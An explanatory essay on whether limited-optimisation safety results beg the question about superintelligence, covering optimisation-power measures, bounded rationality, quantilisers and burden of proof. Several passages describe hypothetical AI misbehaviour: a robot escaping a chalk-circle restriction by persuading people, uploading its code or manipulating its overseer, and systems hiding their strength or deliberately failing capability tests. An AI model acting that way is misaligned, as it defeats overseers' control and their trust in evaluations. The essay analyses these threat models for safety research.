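# Limited optimisation as an argument for AI safety, and the charge that it begs the question about superintelligence

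## Optimisation power, bounded rationality and the kinds of limit

In AI safety research, limited optimisation is the idea that a system with an imperfect goal can stay safe, or do only limited harm, as long as it pursues that goal weakly enough. Researchers have proved for particular kinds of agent that, under stated assumptions, the damage from a faulty goal stays below some bound while the agent's power to steer events stays below some level. Critics answer that these proofs give no reassurance about machines far more capable than people, because the dispute is about whether those machines will stay below that level.

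Such a machine is called a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) applied the word to a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, quotes and calls "provocative but fuzzy". Because the definition requires "virtually all" domains, it excludes the programs that by 2014 already beat the best humans at chess, checkers, backgammon, Othello and Scrabble. A chess program, for example, can only play chess. Benthall's complaint is fair, because Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. Anyone who wants to prove that a system is safe below a certain level needs a scale, and Bostrom's definition doesn't provide one.

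### Counting in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure of optimisation power, meaning how strongly a system steers towards outcomes that it ranks highly. The possible outcomes are ranked by the system's own preferences, and p is the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome the system actually got. The system's optimisation power is then log₂(1/p) bits.

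Suppose 1,024 sealed boxes hold different sums of money and an agent takes the richest. Only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, so the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because ten 2s multiplied together make 1,024. Taking the second-richest box would be 9 bits, since two outcomes in 1,024 are at least that good. The best outcome in a million is about 20 bits, and the best in a trillion about 40. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The measure uses a logarithm because real achievements are extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to produce.

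The figure depends on two things that somebody has to supply, one of which is the ranking. Any particular string of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so a person who chooses the ranking after seeing the string can credit the coin with 30 bits. To guard against this, Yudkowsky proposes that attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if the goal, together with an estimate of the thing's power, gives a shorter description of what it does than leaving the goal out.

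The other is the reference set, the collection of outcomes (with their probabilities) against which p is a share. This matters even more for safety arguments. A solution that any adult would find obvious scores a great many bits against the output of a random noise generator, which would almost never produce it, but next to none against what a person would ordinarily do. The claim that a system stays below 20 bits therefore has no content without a stated reference set.

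A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post describes a case that should worry anyone who hopes to make machines safe by capping their measured optimisation power. An AI's only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads the next time someone flips it. Roughly half of all outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can exert slightly less than 1 bit of optimisation power. Yet it might vaporise the coin and then build a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors around a star, to power an endless check that the coin is really gone. The sphere doesn't affect the measurement because the ranking of outcomes covers only the coin. The obvious repair is to apply the measure to the agent's actions, with ordinary behaviour as the reference, which would give the plan an extremely high score. Some of the safety results take roughly this approach.

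Optimisation power is also different from intelligence. Another commenter imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. This would give him vastly more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call him cleverer. Conversely, a brilliant AI on a disk with no connection to anything has no optimisation power. Limiting a system's intelligence therefore does not limit its power if people then give it money, passwords and tools.

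Optimisation also adds up over repeated tasks. Solving a puzzle with eight possible states, only one of them best, takes 3 bits of optimisation, and solving it again brings the total to 6. A machine that exerts 3 bits on each of a thousand separate decisions exerts 3,000 overall, so capping each decision is very different from capping the total over the machine's working life.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate optimisation power exactly for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal to reason with, and the safety results use it the same way. Nobody should expect to measure directly how many bits of optimisation power a language model has.

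Confusingly, Bostrom uses the phrase "optimization power" for something else. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom defines optimisation power as the effort that engineers or the system itself put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. A finished chess engine that nobody is working on has no optimisation power in this sense, but a great deal in Yudkowsky's. The results about limited optimisation concern optimisation power in Yudkowsky's sense.

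### Bounded agents and weak agents

Economists long modelled people as perfectly rational, always choosing the action with the highest expected value given what they know. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) recounts Herbert Simon's objection that real decision-makers have limited time and limited powers of deliberation. Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, computation and knowledge, so the agent may not find the best action. Simon mostly studied what he called satisficing, in which the agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". For example, someone is satisficing if they take the first flat they find that is within budget and no more than half an hour from work.

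Every agent that could exist is bounded, however capable it is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the simplest reason in *Embedded Agency*: an agent that is part of the world must be smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. Bostrom gives the example of a universe containing only a computer monitor with a million pixels, each either on or off. The monitor has 2 to the power of a million possible states, more than all the computations anyone expects ever to take place in the observable universe. An ideal reasoner would have to weigh every one of these states, along with every other way the world might be. No physical machine will do that, so a superintelligence would be boundedly rational too.

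A machine can be powerful even when brute force fails. Bostrom gives the example of a toy logic with five axioms and one rule of inference. A program looking for a five-line proof can try all 3,125 combinations, but a fifty-line proof has about 8.9 × 10³⁴, too many for the fastest supercomputers. Programs get around this with shortcuts that exploit the structure of the problem, which sacrifice some optimality or generality but still perform well. The chess computer Deep Blue was not perfectly rational, but it played well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

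Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. Perfect rationality is a standard for actions, and it ignores the time that choosing takes. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. The everyday version, from an essay that Edge published, is a bystander who needs more than a few seconds to work out that she should pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car. Russell and Subramanian's alternative, bounded optimality, is a standard for programs. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of all programs that it can run, and V(l, M, E) the value that program l achieves on that machine in a given range of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

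l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M),

which means whichever program does best on that hardware. Since a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them must be the best, even if nobody knows which.

The definition of bounded optimality contains no safety margin, as an example from Russell and Subramanian's paper illustrates. An agent has three decision procedures. The quickest takes 2 seconds and yields a result worth 0.2, the next takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for 0.7. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a single known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a six-second deadline, that is the one worth 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds, so the best program is worth 0.7. The agent is bounded-optimal on both machines, and the improvement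 comes entirely from the faster hardware.

Deliberately weak optimisation differs from bounded optimality, in which a program does as well as its machine allows. A deliberately weak agent could find an action that scores better on its own objective, but its design keeps it from searching for that action or from taking it, as when someone sets a strong chess engine to its beginner level.

People most easily confuse bounded rationality with deliberately limited optimisation when an agent satisfices, meaning that it accepts any option good enough to meet a set standard, because the same behaviour can have either motive. Simon's agent stops searching early because thinking takes time and computation. A safety engineer's satisficer stops early because the highest-scoring option may be a bad one. If thinking took less time and computation, Simon's agent would have a reason to raise its standard,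 but the engineer would still want the standard left where it was. An argument that relies on bounded rationality in Simon's sense therefore relies on limits that tend to loosen as computing improves.

### Proxies, and a baseline to stay near

Designers have reason to limit how hard a machine optimises because it usually pursues a proxy objective. This is the goal the machine receives or trains on, which only approximates what its designers want, as exam scores approximate learning. Goodhart's law says that a proxy tends to stop tracking the true goal once somebody optimises it hard. If a school's funding depends on exam scores, teachers drill past papers, which raises scores without improving learning.

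Bostrom's account of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 suggests that weak optimisers can get into this kind of trouble too. That afternoon a large seller on the American markets used an algorithm to sell futures contracts at a rate tied to liquidity, meaning how easily the market could absorb them. The algorithm measured liquidity by trading volume, which is normally sensible. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves, which drove up the volume. The algorithm responded by selling faster, and prices fell further. At the bottom, the market had lost a trillion dollars in value, and some securities sold for one cent.

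Bostrom points out that the programs were not particularly intelligent. The algorithm relied on volume as a proxy, and the proxy's link to the real quantity broke, partly because of the algorithm's own selling. This was not strictly Goodhart's law, since the algorithm was not trying to push volume up. Still, the case suggests that the level of optimisation at which a bad proxy becomes harmful depends heavily on the setting, and can be low in a fast market with other machines in it.

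One response to untrustworthy proxies is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already have some reason to trust. Designers can describe that behaviour with a base distribution, which is a distribution over actions that they assume to be acceptably safe. For a program that answers customers' letters, it might be the replies that the human staff would send, each with its usual frequency. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to improve on Yudkowsky's measure, uses a similar "default distribution", but over outcomes instead of actions. This distribution describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. In both cases, the assumption that the baseline is safe needs a separate argument.

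Staying close needs a measure of distance, and the common choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the agent takes action a with probability P(a), and the base distribution gives it probability Q(a), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂( P(a) / Q(a) ),

summed over all actions. With a fair coin as the base, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a divergence of about 0.53 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has a divergence of exactly 1. An agent that sometimes does a thing the base distribution never does has an infinite one.

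The two ways of counting bits agree for a quantiliser, an agent that draws its actions from the base distribution but keeps only those in the top share p, ranked by its proxy objective. Each action it keeps becomes 1/p times as likely, and the rest drop to zero probability, so the sum above equals log₂(1/p). An agent restricted to the top 1 in 1,024 of what its human models would do is therefore 10 bits away from them, and Yudkowsky's measure also assigns 10 bits to reaching the top 1 in 1,024.

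The coin-obsessed AI's plan takes less than 1 bit of optimisation measured by its outcome, but its actions are very far from the base distribution, because almost no one asked to stop a coin from landing heads would enclose a star. A limit on KL divergence would therefore exclude the plan, while a limit on outcome bits would not.

### Where a limit might come from

The results about limited optimisation come in many versions, but nearly all of them share one form:

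if optimisation power ≤ c, then harm ≤ B(c).

The level of optimisation power, c, may be measured in bits, as a KL divergence or in training steps, and harm may mean an expected loss or the probability of a disaster. In most versions the bound B(c) increases with c, so the guarantee gradually weakens. The danger threshold is the value of c above which the guarantee no longer rules out catastrophe.

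An engineer may have a flawless proof that a bridge will carry any load under 40 tonnes. A driver who wants to know whether the bridge is safe today still has to find out what the lorries weigh, which he can't learn by checking the proof. The charge of circularity concerns the same gap between proving what follows from a limit and giving a reason to believe that the limit will hold.

A cap is any upper limit on a system's optimisation power. People offer different grounds for believing in one, which can be illustrated by lorries crossing a bridge. An imposed cap is one that designers, companies or governments choose and must keep in force, as when a council bans lorries above 40 tonnes and sets up a weighbridge to enforce the ban. A natural ceiling, for AI, is a cap said to follow from physics, computation, data or the structure of the world. The equivalent for the bridge would be an only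 access road too steep for heavier lorries to climb. A measured cap is inferred from tests in which a given system failed to do something, much as somebody might infer a limit after watching the road for a month and seeing no lorry above 30 tonnes.

Imposed caps can work, sometimes very well. An automatic circuit breaker ended the Flash Crash by halting trading in the futures contracts at 2:45 p.m. When trading resumed five seconds later, prices steadied and soon recovered most of the loss. Bostrom stresses that the exchange had installed the breaker beforehand and let it act without waiting for a person, who would have been too slow. Rules written afterwards are a worse kind of cap, though they are good enough for a game, where failure does little harm. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won the American championship in a naval war game in 1981 and 1982 with fleets so unorthodox that the organisers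 changed the rules to block them.

Natural ceilings exist. Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers, producing a program that always makes the best possible move, and showed that perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. No superintelligence will beat that program at checkers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that games range from fair roulette, where intelligence gains the player nothing, through blackjack, where it gains a little, to chess and Go. How much safety a natural ceiling provides depends on its width as well as its height. The ceiling in checkers covers only the moves on the board, so it doesn't protect the opponent from anything a machine might do away from the board. A ceiling is also reassuring only if it lies below the danger threshold, and one far above human ability may leave plenty of room for catastrophe.

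Measured caps rest on the most direct evidence but tend to go out of date soonest. In Bostrom's survey of game-playing programs, the best Go programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur as of 2012. They had been improving by about one rank a year, and he estimated that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. The 2012 measurement was accurate, but it applied only to the programs tested then.

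## When assuming a limit begs the question

A safety argument that relies on limited optimisation combines a proof with a forecast, and it helps to state them separately. Let D be the danger threshold and C the cap, the highest level of optimisation power that AI systems will reach.

1. Any system that stays below D is safe.
2. AI systems will stay at or below C, and C is below D.
3. So AI systems will be safe.

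The argument is valid, meaning that if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 must be too. A system that never exceeds C never reaches D, and line 1 covers every system below D.

Premise 1 may be a theorem. Suppose someone proves that, for a certain kind of agent, the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a trillion at 0 bits of optimisation power, and the bound doubles with each extra bit. At 30 bits the bound is about one in a thousand. If that is the largest risk anyone will accept, D is 30 bits, and "safe" in premise 1 means having at most about a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. At 40 bits the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing.

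Premise 2 is a forecast, mostly about machines that nobody has built yet. People who worry about superintelligence expect those machines to go far above D, so premise 2 is the claim they dispute. They can accept the whole proof of premise 1 and even use it themselves. If systems below D are safe, and AI turns out not to be safe, then some system must have reached D. Since both sides can use the theorem, it can't settle which of them is right.

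### What makes an argument circular

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has independent reason to accept. In a sense, the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion, so that alone can't be the fault. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, gives a harmless example: all pieces of metal expand when heated, and this is a piece of metal, so it will expand when heated. Physicists can establish the general law without testing this particular piece.

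The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives an example from the philosopher John Biro that has the same logical form but can beg the question. Every member of a committee went to Eton, and Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque went to Eton. If the only way to check the first premise is to look up each member, somebody has to look up Fortesque before asserting it, and they then learn nothing about him from the argument. But if the committee has a bylaw that admits only old Etonians, a person can read the bylaw and learn something new about Fortesque. Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that a good argument needs premises that someone could know without already knowing the conclusion.

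By that standard the argument about AI isn't circular. A physicist might discover that no machine can exceed some level, or inspectors might verify that every developer obeys a limit, and neither would need to know beforehand that AI will be safe. Biro and Siegel distinguish arguments, which are abstract objects, from arguing, which is what people do with them. Any circularity here must therefore be in how people use the argument.

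According to Ritola, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that people beg the question when their belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reason for believing the conclusion. Ritola describes someone who is convinced that a government follows a certain policy. When a leak suggests otherwise, he infers that the leak is false, and he dismisses later leaks because the earlier ones were false. Someone convinced that machines will stay weak could reason in the same way. He attributes the first report of a surprising ability to hype, and later cites the industry's long history of hype as evidence that machines stay weak. He begs the question even if better evidence would support everything he believes, because he isn't relying on that evidence.

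Other philosophers judge the charge by the state of the dispute. Walton (1991) treats begging the question as a tactic for evading a legitimate burden of proof, and in *Begging the question as a pragmatic fallacy* (1994) he argues that nobody can properly assess it outside a dialogue. According to *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question* (2006), Aristotle's account already allows the fallacy to be treated both as a failure of knowledge and as a failure in debate.

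Frank Jackson supplies a test that is easier to apply. Davies (2008), in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, explains that Jackson distinguishes two purposes in putting forward an argument. A speaker may want to tease out the consequences of what a listener already believes, which takes no new evidence. Or she may want to convince a doubter, in which case she implicitly offers to lend him her evidence for the premises. The loan can fail, because what counts as evidence depends on what else a person believes. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H, given background beliefs B, when

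Pr(H | E and B) > Pr(H | B),

that is, when learning E makes H more probable. On Jackson's test, an argument begs the question if any sane person who doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs that leave the speaker's evidence with no force.

Suppose the evidence for premise 2 is that no AI system has yet reached D. An optimist starts out 50% confident that some cap will permanently keep AI below D. He thinks that without a cap, there is an 80% chance that some system would have reached D by now. The evidence should raise his confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. A pessimist also starts at 50%, but she never expected any system to reach D before the 2040s. In her view, today's systems would fall short whether or not a cap exists, so the evidence leaves her at 50%. Both have calculated correctly. If the optimist has no further argument, he begs the question against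 her, even though his own confidence is reasonable given what he believes.

Someone with excellent evidence can also beg the question by leaving it out of the argument. In an example of Sinnott-Armstrong's, a lawyer presents strong evidence that his client is innocent, but his closing argument is only that she is innocent because she is innocent. An engineer who knew good physical reasons for putting C below D, but simply asserted premise 2, would beg the question in the same way. Her belief would be well founded, but a doubter would have no reason to share it.

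Ritola concludes that philosophers need both kinds of account, one for the relations between propositions and one for how people reason. For AI, the two accounts lead to much the same demand. Anyone who uses the three-line argument to reassure people about superintelligence must give them a reason to think that C is below D, and someone who expects superintelligence must be able to recognise it as a reason.

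### A limit can exist and still be too high

Critics sometimes call an argument circular when its real fault is a gap in the reasoning. An example is the argument that AI systems will always have limits, systems with limits are safe, and AI systems will therefore be safe. In the first premise, "limits" means that C is finite, which nobody disputes, but the second premise is true only if "limits" means that C is below D. This fault is called equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a syllogism in which the end of life is death, happiness is the end of life, and death is therefore happiness.

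Suppose someone proves that no AI system will ever exert more than 200 bits, while D is 30. Under the toy theorem above, the bound on the probability of catastrophe at 200 bits would be 1.6 × 10⁴⁸, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. The proof would be valid and wouldn't beg the question, but it would offer no reassurance, since 200 bits is only an upper limit and the true figure might be 25 or 190.

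C and D must also use the same ranking and the same reference set to be comparable. A chatbot might be only 25 bits from ordinary human replies but hundreds of bits from random typing. If one team measures C against human behaviour and another calculates D against random typing, we can't conclude anything from C being smaller than D.

Davies came to these topics through what he calls the problem of armchair knowledge. It arises when a philosopher can apparently know the premises of a valid argument without investigation, although the conclusion is the kind of claim that only investigation can settle. Reassurance about AI can raise the same problem. A philosopher can show from the armchair that every agent is bounded, and hence that C is finite. But whether C is below D is an empirical question that depends on chips, algorithms, data and how much skill it takes to do serious damage.

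People also mistake another fault, changing the subject, for circularity. It is traditionally called *ignoratio elenchi*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who answers the claim that Calgary is Canada's fastest-growing city with a sound argument that it isn't the biggest. An AI safety argument has the same fault if it answers a question about superintelligence with a proof about a system that is stipulated never to do much better than a person. If a system has to perform at roughly human level to stay below D, then no superintelligence is below D, and the proof is about a different kind of system. That system may be well worth building, but it would be wrong to call it a safe superintelligence. Whether any system could greatly outperform people and still stay below the danger threshold is an open question, which has to be settled separately for each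 result.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out conditions that a formal model must meet before anyone can use it to assess whether AI might cause human extinction. One condition is that whoever designed or chose the model was at least trying to represent reality fairly accurately. The paper gives the example of a model of a world exactly like ours, except that building advanced agentic AI is impossible. According to the paper, this model fails the condition and would still fail if such AI really were impossible, because nobody knows that it is. The condition concerns how the modeller arrived at the assumption. Premise 2 has the same problem when someone asserts it without evidence, because even if it is true, they haven't given anyone else a reason to believe it.

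### Theorems, design limits and tests

A conditional theorem about limited optimisation doesn't by itself beg the question about superintelligence, because it makes no claim about how powerful AI will be and so assumes nothing that worried readers deny. A company that later cites the theorem as proof that its future systems will be safe adds premise 2, and the charge of circularity applies to its argument. The theorem also has a legitimate use, of the kind Jackson calls teasing out. An engineer who already intends to build a weak system can learn from it how weak the system needs to be.

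However, someone who accepts the theorem may still reject premise 1 for a separate reason. The theorem is about a mathematical model, while premise 1 is about machines in the world. Kovarik and colleagues rule out some models as uninformative, including one in which the agent has just two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". Real actions don't come with these labels, and much of the difficulty of making AI safe comes from the difficulty of defining harm. Kovarik and colleagues apply their conditions to arguments that AI is dangerous, but a proof of safety in so simple a model would be just as hard to apply to real machines.

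When a designer sets the cap, premise 2 starts to resemble the Etonian bylaw. A person can read the bylaw without checking Fortesque's schooling, and an auditor can inspect a limit on an AI system without first deciding whether the system is safe. The argument doesn't beg the question if it concludes only that this system will be safe while the limit is in force. It does if someone extends the conclusion to AI in general without saying so, since one firm's bylaw doesn't bind other firms.

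A cap also has to hold against the system it restrains. An engineer might argue that her system is too weak to remove its cap, and that the cap is what keeps it weak. This reasoning can be sound even though it looks circular. If the system starts below the cap, and no system below the cap can remove it, the system will stay below until somebody else raises the cap. But the reasoning can't establish that the system started below the cap. A system that was already too strong when the engineer applied the cap could behave like a weak one for as long as that served its goals. She therefore needs separate evidence of how strong the system was at the start, because without it her argument is circular.

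Inferring a limit on a model's abilities from today's tests requires care about which alternatives the tests rule out. Sinnott-Armstrong uses the idea of a contrast class, the set of alternatives against which a reason counts. Seeing a hand is a reason to believe that it is a hand rather than a foot, but not obviously a reason to believe that it exists in an external world rather than that I am merely having the experience of seeing one. Similarly, a model's failure on a hacking test is a reason to think that it can't hack, as opposed to being able to hack and doing so when asked. The failure is a much weaker reason to think that the model can't hack, as opposed to being able to and deliberately failing, and it is hardly any reason to think that next year's model won't be able to.

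So someone can use test results to support premise 2 for a particular model over a particular period without begging the question, as long as the test would have exposed the ability if the model had it. The pessimist in the earlier example could accept such a result without changing her beliefs. She objects to extending it to untested systems.

### Why cryptographers may assume a weak attacker

Cryptographers rely on an assumption that looks a lot like premise 2. Most of their security proofs cover only attackers with limited computing power. A typical proof shows how to turn any program that breaks a cipher into one that solves some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of an enormous number, in not much more time. If no attacker can solve the problem in the time available, no attacker can break the cipher. Cryptographers have to assume that this condition holds, because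 nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

Hardly anyone thinks a cipher's security proof begs the question by assuming that attackers aren't too powerful, even though the point of a cipher is to defeat powerful attackers. The assumption has independent support, because mathematicians, spies and criminals have had decades to find fast ways of factoring, with fame or money as the reward.

Those decades brought some surprises. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, issued a public challenge that could be solved by factoring a 129-digit number. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. Some 600 volunteers, sharing the work over the internet, factored the number in 1994. That same year Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, if anyone built one, could factor quickly, and cryptographers have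 since designed ciphers that rest on other problems. One of these, SIKE, survived years of scrutiny before two researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour's work on an ordinary computer.

Cryptographers cope with such shocks partly by leaving a margin, so they do compare C with D. A common cipher uses 128-bit keys. Picking the right key out of 2¹²⁸ would count as 128 bits of optimisation, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The designers estimated what attackers could do and chose a key length that put the danger threshold far above it. If the estimate turns out too low, they can use longer keys. AI developers can't set a margin this way, because nobody chooses how much skill it takes to cause a catastrophe and nobody knows the figure.

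The two assumptions also differ in how people can test them. Cryptographers can invite anyone to try breaking a practice cipher, because doing so harms no one. Kovarik and colleagues point out that people shouldn't directly test the hypothesis that AI might cause extinction unless they are already confident that it is false, and that even indirect tests typically require building powerful AI. The results have differed as well. Attempts to disprove the assumption that factoring is hard have mostly failed, at least with ordinary computers and long enough keys, whereas the people building AI have often succeeded in challenging the assumption that it will stay weak, as DeepMind did with Go.

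Even in cryptography, a security proof covers only the attacks it describes. Instead of searching through 2¹²⁸ possible keys, an attacker can bribe the clerk who holds the right one, which takes almost no computation. An AI system restricted in one kind of calculation might similarly get around the restriction, so evidence for a cap has to cover the routes to harm as well as the amount of computing. Cryptography shows that a proof resting on an assumed limit can deserve trust, and that earning this trust takes a lot of work by people who would be glad to prove the assumption wrong.

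### The same charge against arguments for catastrophe

Arguments that AI will be catastrophic often concern a "sufficiently capable" system, and using this phrase can beg the question just as easily as assuming a limit. Let X be the level of optimisation power above which a catastrophe is practically certain. The pessimist then argues that any system above X will cause a catastrophe and that AI systems will go above X, so AI systems will cause a catastrophe. The argument is valid, but its second premise is what an optimist denies.

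Kovarik and colleagues examine the most extreme form of the claim about systems above X, which they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. This is the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," will lead to human extinction. Their representative argument for it begins with the difficulty of specifying what people value, since ideas such as happiness and being alive are hard to define formally. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. Enough disruption would kill people, who need their bodies and their environment to survive. The argument's final step is that restrictions on the agent won't prevent this, because by default they fail against a sufficiently powerful agent.

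To illustrate how restrictions might fail, they imagine a powerful robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade someone outside to carry out its instructions, perhaps by promising to put them in charge of the Earth. It might upload its code to a computer over WiFi, damage its own cameras so that it can't see the circle, or rub out the chalk. Or it might find a way of manipulating its overseer that nobody had foreseen.

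These are substantive reasons to distrust restrictions, but if "sufficiently powerful" means "powerful enough to get past any restriction", the last step of the argument is true by definition and doesn't establish whether such an agent will ever exist. This would be the counterpart of stipulating that a system is weak and then calling it safe. Anyone who used that definition to make a prediction about next year's models would be assuming what they needed to show.

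Kovarik and colleagues avoid this mistake by stipulating agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and explicitly taking no position on whether such agents are realistic or whether the law is true. They call this version of the law weak because it predicts extinction only in the limit of extreme optimisation, so even someone sceptical of AI risk could accept it. A "quantitative version" would try to estimate X, the amount of optimisation it takes to cause undesirable outcomes, and how X varies with the goal. They don't attempt this.

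X may also be much higher than D. A critic who shows that C exceeds D has removed a guarantee of safety, but hasn't shown that the system will cause a catastrophe. Suppose D is 30 bits, X is 500 and AI systems level off at 200. The optimist's argument fails because 200 is above 30, and the pessimist's fails because 200 is below 500. Either might still be right about the outcome, but would need another argument.

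Estimating X would be hard. Kovarik and colleagues argue that an informative model has to contain an environment the agent can take apart, outcomes that represent human extinction, and at least one of the ways round a restriction. It also can't treat things like happiness or harm as basic ingredients. Each of these requirements seems to make a model more complicated. Rigorous theory also requires experts to find near-optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are near-optimal, which is feasible for some variants of poker but not for the real world. Learning by experiment instead might involve building increasingly powerful AI, so they suggest that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods". They allow that researchers might split the problem into parts simple enough to study separately. If they are right about the difficulty, it doesn't justify pessimists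 in treating X as known or optimists in treating it as out of reach.

### Who has to prove what

One simple rule about the burden of proof is that whoever asserts something has to support it when challenged or withdraw it. Rhode (2017) calls this position dialogical egalitarianism. Under this rule, the optimist has to defend the claim that C is below D, and the pessimist the claim that AI will exceed X. A bystander who says only that the optimist hasn't made his case has much less to defend.

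The rule also stops either side from winning by default. Inferring that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false is traditionally called an appeal to ignorance. Concluding that AI will pass the danger threshold, or that it won't, just because nobody has proved the opposite is an inference of this kind.

The two sides don't need the same level of confidence when deciding whether to build a system, though. Someone who wants to build a powerful system because of the three-line argument needs to be very confident of premise 2, because the conclusion is no more secure than its weakest premise. Someone who urges caution doesn't have to claim that AI will exceed X, or even that it will probably exceed D. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a planned system will pass D, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk from that route is then 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200. Engineers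 wouldn't open a bridge with that chance of collapse, and drivers could object to opening it without proving that it would fall.

This is an advantage for the pessimist, who still needs evidence. The 5% and the 10% are also claims about the world, and an optimist may fairly ask where they came from. If the only answer is that a sufficiently capable system would pass D, the pessimist has begged the question again with smaller numbers. A better answer would cite how quickly systems have been improving, what they can already do, and how well their limits have withstood attempts to break them. An optimist defending premise 2 would need the same kinds of evidence.

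## Quantilisers: a safety bound that loosens as selection tightens

The safety result for quantilisers is among the simplest about limited optimisation. The proof takes a few lines, and the designer sets the limit with a single number. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market. If the AI always takes the plan with the highest expected profit, it may cause a market crash, because its goal doesn't account for crashes.

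Taylor's agent needs a base distribution, a proxy objective and a fraction q between 0 and 1. For the trading AI, the base distribution might be the plans that human traders would write, each with its usual frequency. The agent ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q and draws one of those at random. If q is 0.01 and a program that imitates traders has written 1,000 plans, the agent keeps the ten highest-ranked plans and picks one at random. At q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q shrinks towards 0 it acts more like an agent that always takes the most profitable plan any trader might write.

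### Why the bound holds

Each surviving plan becomes 1/q times as likely as it was among the traders, except that a plan straddling the cut-off gets only whatever probability is left over. If the base distribution gives action a the probability Q(a), and the quantiliser gives it P(a), then

P(a) ≤ Q(a) / q, for every action a.

Let h(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that the proxy leaves out, and suppose that h(a) is never negative. Let c be the expected hidden cost when the traders choose, which is the sum of Q(a)h(a) over all actions. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is then

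Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (Q(a) / q) h(a) = c / q.

The designer only needs to know how much hidden damage the traders do on average, not which plans do it. If that average, c, is $1, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has an expected hidden cost of at most $100. With q at one in a billion, the bound is $1 billion. A quantiliser exerts log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so the bound starts at c when q is 1, and each halving of q adds one bit and doubles the bound. A q of one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits.

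The bound describes the worst case. Suppose traders write a certain market-crashing plan once in a million times, it does $1 million of damage, and nothing else they write does any. That makes c equal to $1. If the crashing plan is also the most profitable, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks it once in 10,000 times, for an expected cost of $100, which is exactly the bound. At q = one in a million, it picks the plan every time. Reducing q further does no more harm, but the bound keeps rising because it must also cover the possibility of a plan that does $1 billion of damage and that traders write once in a billion times. A designer who doesn't know which plans do damage can't tell which case applies. If profitable plans are no more damaging on average than unprofitable ones, the expected cost does not rise above $1, however small q is.

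The same proof also bounds the probability of a catastrophe. If h(a) is the probability that action a causes one, then c is the probability that an action drawn from the base distribution causes one. The toy theorem in the previous section was this bound, with a risk that started at one in a trillion and doubled with each bit. Its danger threshold of 30 bits depended heavily on that starting figure. If human behaviour carried a one-in-a-million risk instead, and people still accepted no more than one in a thousand, the threshold would fall to about 10 bits.

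### The best policy under a cost constraint

Taylor also proved that quantilising is the best policy for a designer who insists that the agent's expected hidden cost never exceed 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. An agent that gave some action a probability above Q(a)/q would break this rule, because all the hidden cost might lie in that action. The rule therefore caps the probability of each action a at Q(a)/q. A quantiliser gets the highest expected proxy score under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

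"Best" here means the highest expected proxy score among policies that satisfy the rule. Plain imitation also satisfies it and has a smaller upper bound on hidden cost, but it doesn't use the proxy.

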